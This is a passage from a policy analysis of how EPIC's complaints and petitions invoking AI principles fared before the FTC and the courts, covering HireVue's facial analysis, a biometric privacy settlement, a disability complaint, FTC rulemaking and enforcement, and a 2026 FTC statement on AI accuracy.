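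The research explains why HireVue could drop the feature with little loss, but it probably doesn't explain the whole decision. In WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), Parker acknowledged that public outcry had influenced the decision. He said facial analysis added some value for customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern". Just after mentioning EPIC's complaint, Kahn also reported that HireVue had acted partly in response to criticism.

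The effect of the complaint is difficult to separate from that of the press coverage. The Washington Post had published a critical investigation in October 2019, about two weeks before EPIC filed, and other outlets had followed. The complaint then gave journalists a new story. EPIC's archived case page lists about 30 reports from November 2019 to June 2021 under a heading about the complaint in the news, though a few are duplicates. HireVue might have come under enough pressure without EPIC, but the complaint clearly helped keep the subject in the news during the months when the company made its decision.

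O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, carried out the outside audit in April and May 2020. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (ORCAA, 2020) states that the removal of visual features "began before audit", so the audit cannot have been the original cause. HireVue published the audit and the decision on facial analysis together, which made it easy to think that one had led to the other, although its announcement said that it had made the change "independently".

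Illinois law may have had some influence on HireVue's decision to stop analysing faces, though HireVue did not give it as a reason. The state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020, imposed transparency and consent duties on employers that use AI to analyse video interviews. HireVue said it supported the Act. Dropping facial analysis would not clearly have freed employers from those duties if they still used AI to score applicants' recorded words. Illinois' older Biometric Information Privacy Act gave HireVue a better reason to stop, because it covers scans of face geometry and lets individuals sue for damages.

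HireVue most likely dropped facial analysis because public criticism had made it a liability at about the time the company's research showed that it had little value. EPIC deserves part of the credit for the criticism. There is much less reason to credit the Guidelines, since HireVue did not mention them in its announcement and none of the twelve principles rules out analysing faces as such.

### What HireVue kept

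HireVue continued to score speech. EPIC objected that using speech, intonation and behaviour posed similar privacy and discrimination risks. Parker told SHRM that HireVue mainly transcribed answers and assessed their content, and did not analyse accent or diction. In the same article, Zuloaga said that pauses and tone were small factors in the model and that the company was reviewing them for bias.

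HireVue's announcement quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This is some evidence on the fairness allegation, but the audit was narrow. ORCAA examined one use, pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, and did not cover the custom models that HireVue built for individual employers. HireVue called this use "a representative use case", but ORCAA wrote that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's account of which improvements the company had made.

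To check fairness, HireVue tested whether each group's pass rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a standard rule of thumb in US employment law. It ran these tests for race, ethnicity, gender and age, but considered disability and religion only where it had the data, which it often did not. On accuracy, ORCAA found that the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. This does not establish that high scorers do the job better, a question that EPIC's allegation about validity would cover.

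One change HireVue made after the audit conflicts with another of the Guidelines, which calls for a final decision by a person. The software had set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score. Applicants from minority groups gave very short answers more often, so human reviewers received a disproportionate number of their videos. HireVue closed the gap by having the algorithm score short answers too, which treats the groups more equally but takes human reviewers out of the process.

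HireVue became somewhat more open. After the audit, it added messages to help applicants understand whether an algorithm was evaluating them. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) explains in general terms how the company trains its scoring models and how it aims to minimise score differences between demographic groups. The transparency principle concerns individual decisions, so a general explanation falls short of it.

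### The Illinois biometric suit

Applicants had more success under a state statute. On 27 January 2022, Deyerler sued HireVue in an Illinois court over an interview she had taken in about September 2019. *Class Action Complaint* (Deyerler, 2022) alleges that the company scanned her face without the written notice and consent required by the state's biometric privacy law, and published no policy on how long it kept such data. The law provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or wilful one. She sued only under this law and did not rely on the Guidelines.

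The case moved to federal court, where five other applicants joined her. HireVue argued that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). In the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois's *Memorandum Order* (2024), Judge Jeremy Daniel dismissed the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from the data but let the other claims continue. He also rejected HireVue's argument that the video interview law displaced the biometric law. He had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that HireVue broke the law.

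The definition of a biometric identifier was a much smaller obstacle than the definition of facial recognition had been for EPIC. The Illinois statute expressly lists "face geometry", and the judge held that alleging its collection was enough for the case to proceed.

The judge refused to dismiss an amended version of the suit in November 2025. Two months later the three remaining applicants dropped it by agreement with HireVue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Dropping it was probably a step towards settling in state court. On 25 June 2026 a court in Lake County, Illinois, preliminarily approved a $3.75 million settlement with HireVue over biometric data, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers interviews from 27 January 2017, exactly five years before Deyerler sued,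 and has three class representatives.

Eligible applicants could expect about $150 each, subject to final approval. The court scheduled the approval hearing for 28 October 2026. HireVue denies that it collected biometric data covered by the law and says it retired the last of the models at issue by February 2023.

### The disability complaint

On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed discrimination claims with state and federal agencies against HireVue and the software company Intuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). The ACLU represented D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and received a bonus each year. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit required a HireVue interview. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she asked for human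 captioning and did not get it. After rejecting her, Intuit passed on feedback that included advice to "practice active listening".

Part of the ACLU's case against the scoring is an inference from a study in which several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. The ACLU argues that HireVue's system is likely to have similar problems. If so, HireVue's move away from analyzing faces may have made matters worse for applicants like D.K., because more of the score now depends on an accurate transcript. HireVue had known about the risk since at least 2020, when ORCAA listed a study of how accents affect scores as still in progress.

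EPIC's allegation that HireVue had not shown its assessments to be free of bias would cover this case. But the ACLU based its claims on Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which already prohibit discrimination in hiring and promotion. It did not base them on the Guidelines. Under the disability law, D.K. could also claim that Intuit should have provided the captions, a duty that the Guidelines do not mention.

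## Did the Federal Trade Commission adopt the Guidelines in rules or enforcement?

There is no public sign that the FTC has written the Guidelines into a rule, and EPIC's one direct attempt to get such a rule did not produce one. On 3 February 2020, three months after the HireVue complaint, EPIC petitioned the agency to regulate the use of AI in commerce. On its case page, EPIC calls the petition "the first formal effort to establish federal regulations for commercial AI use".

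### What EPIC had to show

The FTC can write trade regulation rules under 15 U.S.C. § 57a. These rules must "define with specificity" which acts or practices are unfair or deceptive, and may include requirements meant to prevent them. Once a rule is in force, breaking it normally counts as a violation of Section 5, so the FTC does not have to prove in each case that the practice is unfair.

Before proposing a rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices are "prevalent". It can point to cease and desist orders it has issued against them, or to other information that indicates a "widespread pattern". EPIC relied on the second option, citing a Gartner survey in which 37% of organisations used AI and a McKinsey survey in which nearly half of respondents said their organisations had built at least one AI capability into their standard processes.

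These surveys show that many businesses use AI, but § 57a requires a pattern of unfair practices. A supermarket that uses AI to forecast demand for milk would count as an AI user in both surveys. EPIC blurred this difference by writing that "commercial applications of AI" had become prevalent. Its examples of unfair practices came from about a dozen named companies, which is weak support for a rule covering the whole economy.

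EPIC had better arguments for a rule over case-by-case enforcement. AI was spreading quickly, and a rule would define unlawful practices in advance and make it easier for the FTC to act against them. It would also stop companies from arguing that they had no fair notice of what the law required, as the medical laboratory LabMD did when the FTC took action over its data security.

However, the LabMD decision that EPIC cited works against using the Guidelines as a legal standard. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it told LabMD to overhaul its security without specifying how. The judges also wrote that the FTC must find its standards of unfairness in the Constitution, statutes or the common law. The Guidelines would fail on both counts because they are twelve short principles from a civil society coalition. The FTC could have turned them into specific duties,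 but EPIC offered no draft text and asked for a rule requiring "accountability, transparency, and fairness".

EPIC had some support inside the agency. In January 2020, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter said that the § 57a procedure was "slow and imperfect" but available, and that a well-drafted rule might impose transparency, accountability and remedies. EPIC also quoted the other four commissioners, but in the quoted remarks they only acknowledged that AI raised problems or that the FTC had some power over it.

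### How the Guidelines organised the evidence

EPIC sorted its examples, which involved very different technologies, under four failings (opacity, lack of accountability, bias and secret profiling). It introduced each failing with principles from the OECD text, the Guidelines or both, and also cited the White House budget office's draft guidance under the first two.

The section on opacity discusses HireVue and its competitors, then software that screens pupils' communications on school laptops, insurers that collect live health data, and DNA testing services with proprietary algorithms. Some of this is speculative. EPIC wrote that insurers' data "may be fed into undisclosed risk assessment tools", which is a reason to investigate but weak evidence that the practice is widespread.

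Clearview AI was the main example of missing accountability. The company had collected billions of facial images without consent and built an app that could identify a person from one photo. Hundreds of law enforcement agencies were using it before the public learned it existed. This is a good example for the unfairness test because people cannot avoid a system they have never heard of. But these people are not Clearview's customers, so EPIC had much the same difficulty describing them as injured consumers as it had with HireVue's applicants.

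The evidence on bias was the strongest. NIST had tested facial recognition algorithms from most of the industry and found them up to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a non-white person than for a white one. Researchers at Stanford and MIT had examined three commercial facial analysis tools and found error rates of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. In another test, Amazon's Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots.

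EPIC made surprisingly little use of the Guidelines here. It took its account of fairness from the OECD principles and quoted only the public safety principle from the Guidelines. That principle concerns systems that control physical devices, and none of the section's examples is such a system. The Guidelines' fairness principle, which EPIC had quoted a few pages earlier, would have fitted.

EPIC cited two companies besides Clearview as examples of secret profiling. Airbnb had bought Trooly, which had patented software for judging a person's "trustworthiness" from databases, blogs and social networks. According to the patent, the software could identify traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and involvement with drugs or sex work. EPIC acknowledged that nobody outside Airbnb knew which of these capabilities the company used. That uncertainty supports the complaint about secrecy but makes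 the injury harder to prove.

The other company was Universal Tennis, whose algorithm rates players, including children under 13. EPIC had filed a complaint about it in May 2017, more than a year before the Guidelines existed. Players could not opt out and did not know the logic behind their ratings. But EPIC said nearly all organised US leagues used the system, so its existence was hardly secret. The Guidelines' transparency principle covers a hidden formula better than the ban on secret profiling does.

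### Two overstatements in the petition

In the HireVue complaint, EPIC had called only the OECD principles established public policy. In the petition, EPIC introduced its policy texts as "widely adopted legal standards". It then wrote that commercial uses of AI "routinely violate established public policy frameworks", and named both the OECD principles and the Guidelines.

Nothing had happened to the Guidelines in those three months to justify giving them a higher status, and EPIC did not name a government that had endorsed them. EPIC partly conceded this by applying "U.S.-endorsed" only to the OECD principles. Its best argument was that the budget office guidance, which covered all federal agencies, "incorporates many of the precepts" of both texts, but the guidance was still a draft. If it did contain some of the same ideas, EPIC could have cited it for those ideas, but that would have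 given no authority to the rest of the Guidelines.

EPIC also cited a Pew survey in which majorities called automated decisions unacceptable for several uses, including job interviews (67%) and consumer scoring (68%). A commissioner might conclude from these figures that a rule would be popular, but popularity does not make a policy established, and § 45(n) would have prevented the FTC from relying primarily on policy anyway.

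EPIC's second overstatement was that the OECD principles and the Guidelines both "strictly prohibit secret profiling". The Guidelines do so explicitly, but the OECD phrase EPIC quoted, about making people "aware of their interactions with AI systems", is a call for disclosure, which is much narrower than a ban. Someone whose face is in Clearview's database may never interact with the system, and an Airbnb guest could know that the company uses AI without knowing that it is scoring them.

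This matters because the US government had endorsed the OECD principles but not the Guidelines. If the OECD principles had banned secret profiling, EPIC could have told the FTC that the government already supported a ban. Only the Guidelines banned it, however. EPIC could have said so openly and defended the ban through the unfairness test.

### What happened to the petition

An FTC spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had received the petition and declined to comment further, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). That seems to be the only public response. EPIC's case page lists no reply, and there is no public sign that the FTC granted or denied the request.

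When EPIC (2020) announced the petition, it cited the budget office guidance in support of a rule and did not mention the Guidelines. That was sensible, since a federal agency is more likely to listen to the White House than to a coalition in Brussels.

The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection issued guidance on AI and algorithms two months later, in April 2020. *A New Frontier or Back to Basics* (Kass, Munkittrick and Moser, 2020) described it as a follow-up to a 2018 FTC hearing, so it may not have been a response to EPIC. In its petition, EPIC had cited an FTC event on the same subject as evidence that the agency was already interested. The FTC published more advice in April 2021, in a blog post on truth, fairness and equity in companies' use of AI. Such guidance explains how the agency reads existing law but cannot create the enforceable duties that EPIC wanted.

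### The 2022 proposal on commercial surveillance

In August 2022, the FTC came closest to what EPIC had asked for when it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the first formal step towards a possible rule. In the notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the FTC asked whether it should regulate how companies collect, analyse, keep and sell consumer data. The notice overlapped with EPIC's petition on profiling but was much broader on matters such as data security.

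Some of the FTC's reasons for considering a rule resemble EPIC's. According to JD Supra's *FTC Launches Detailed Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Commercial surveillance, Data Security*, the agency thought a rule could provide clarity and predictability that case-by-case action might not. It also argued that injunctions do not always prevent harm, and that monetary relief is hard to apply when the injury is not financial. Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022) noted that the FTC had until then mainly policed data misuse case by case, so the notice was a change of approach.

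It is weak evidence that the petition worked, because these are the standard reasons for writing any rule and Slaughter had raised the idea before EPIC filed. In the opening pages of the notice, the FTC based its case on press reports, academic research and its own enforcement actions. It described harms that are "difficult if not impossible" for one person to avoid, which is close to the language of the unfairness test. JD Supra reported that the FTC cited enacted laws as comparable regulation, including the EU's data protection regulation and several US state privacy acts.

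The FTC also asked the public for evidence of how prevalent the harmful practices were. EPIC had needed this information and mostly lacked it, and the FTC was still collecting it two and a half years after the petition.

EPIC (2022) responded that November with more than 220 pages of comments, including an appendix of "proposed unfairness statements". The comments fit § 57a better than the petition had, because the FTC has to connect each practice it regulates to the legal test. But there is no sign that a final rule followed. The FTC's (2025) summary of its AI work from June 2021 to January 2025 does include a ban on fake reviews and testimonials, a far narrower subject than EPIC's.

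### Enforcement under Section 5

The FTC continued to enforce case by case, and in at least one case it acted against conduct that also violated the Guidelines. In December 2023 it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in stores. According to EPIC, the agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to monitor, assess or test the accuracy of the matches, and that this had injured consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people.

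An advocate could describe the same failures as breaches of the Guidelines' principles on assessment, accuracy and fairness. The FTC did not need those principles to bring the case, because it could allege a substantial injury that shoppers could not reasonably avoid. Because the case ended in a stipulated order, it shows how the FTC was willing to use Section 5, but not whether a court would have agreed.

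A year earlier the FTC had accused Passport Automotive Group, a car dealer, of unfairly charging Black and Latino customers more than similar white customers. The case matters for AI because the FTC treated discrimination itself as an unfair practice. If that theory holds for prices set by a dealer, it should also hold for prices set by an algorithm.

Groups other than EPIC have asked the FTC to act on AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, for example, filed a complaint against OpenAI in 2023.

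In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, that had banned the company from offering services likely to help users write false reviews. Coyer (2026) reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* that the FTC cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires agencies to roll back decisions that impede AI innovation.

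In the same article, Chris Mufarrige, who heads the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said of the agency's plans for new rules that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related". Four days before he spoke, the FTC published another person's petition for a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI to profile customers or manipulate prices, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The FTC invited public comment on that petition, but Mufarrige's remark suggests that the agency is unlikely to do much more.

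### The 2026 policy statement

The FTC was reluctant to write rules, but it did propose a policy statement on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It released the proposal on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. There is no sign yet of a final version.

The agency's theory is that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers its AI system towards an ideological aim. Companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems are suitable for certain tasks, and consumers reasonably expect objective and accurate answers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC excluded "hallucinations", or false answers that a model produces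 by mistake, because they result from technical limits, not a design decision.

The dispute is over steering done to comply with a state law. The FTC wrote in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that such steering may still be deceptive. A company might avoid the problem by telling consumers that its model puts other objectives ahead of what they asked for or would expect. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI Act and suggested that federal law overrides this kind of state law where the two conflict.

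Colorado was an odd target because, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the state had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The FTC itself called the Act "recently revised".

EPIC asked the FTC on 31 July to rescind the statement. It argued that only Congress can override state AI laws in this way, and that Congress had tried and failed. It also disputed that the state laws are extreme. More than half of the states had enacted some AI legislation, but most of the bills dealt with limited uses such as deepfakes or chatbots for children.

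On deception, EPIC argued that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law and not to discriminate. That is true, but it does not fully answer the FTC. A consumer can also expect a company's chatbot to give an accurate answer, and the FTC is concerned with that expectation. EPIC also overstated the agency's position when it wrote that the FTC treats compliance itself as a deceptive act. According to the FTC, the deception is steering the output without telling anyone, and disclosure may cure it.

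EPIC's unfairness argument was more convincing. People who lose a job or a home because of a biased algorithm suffer a substantial injury, and they seldom choose the software that screens them. EPIC concluded that Section 5 probably already prohibits much of the discrimination these state laws cover. It cited Rite Aid, Passport Automotive and the FTC's 2021 blog post, so the agency would have to explain why its view had changed.

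EPIC's comment did not mention the Guidelines or the OECD principles. Citing the Guidelines would have been risky because they require both accuracy and fairness without ranking them. The FTC was claiming that some states were sacrificing accuracy for fairness, so it could have quoted the accuracy principle against EPIC. It would also have been awkward for EPIC to cite voluntary principles while arguing that states had to legislate because AI companies had broken their voluntary commitments.

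EPIC did not use the statutory sentence on "established public policies" either, though it had a much stronger basis for doing so than in 2020, when it tried to apply the phrase to a civil society text. By 2026 it could have cited enacted state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which are far closer to the formal sources the FTC has traditionally wanted.
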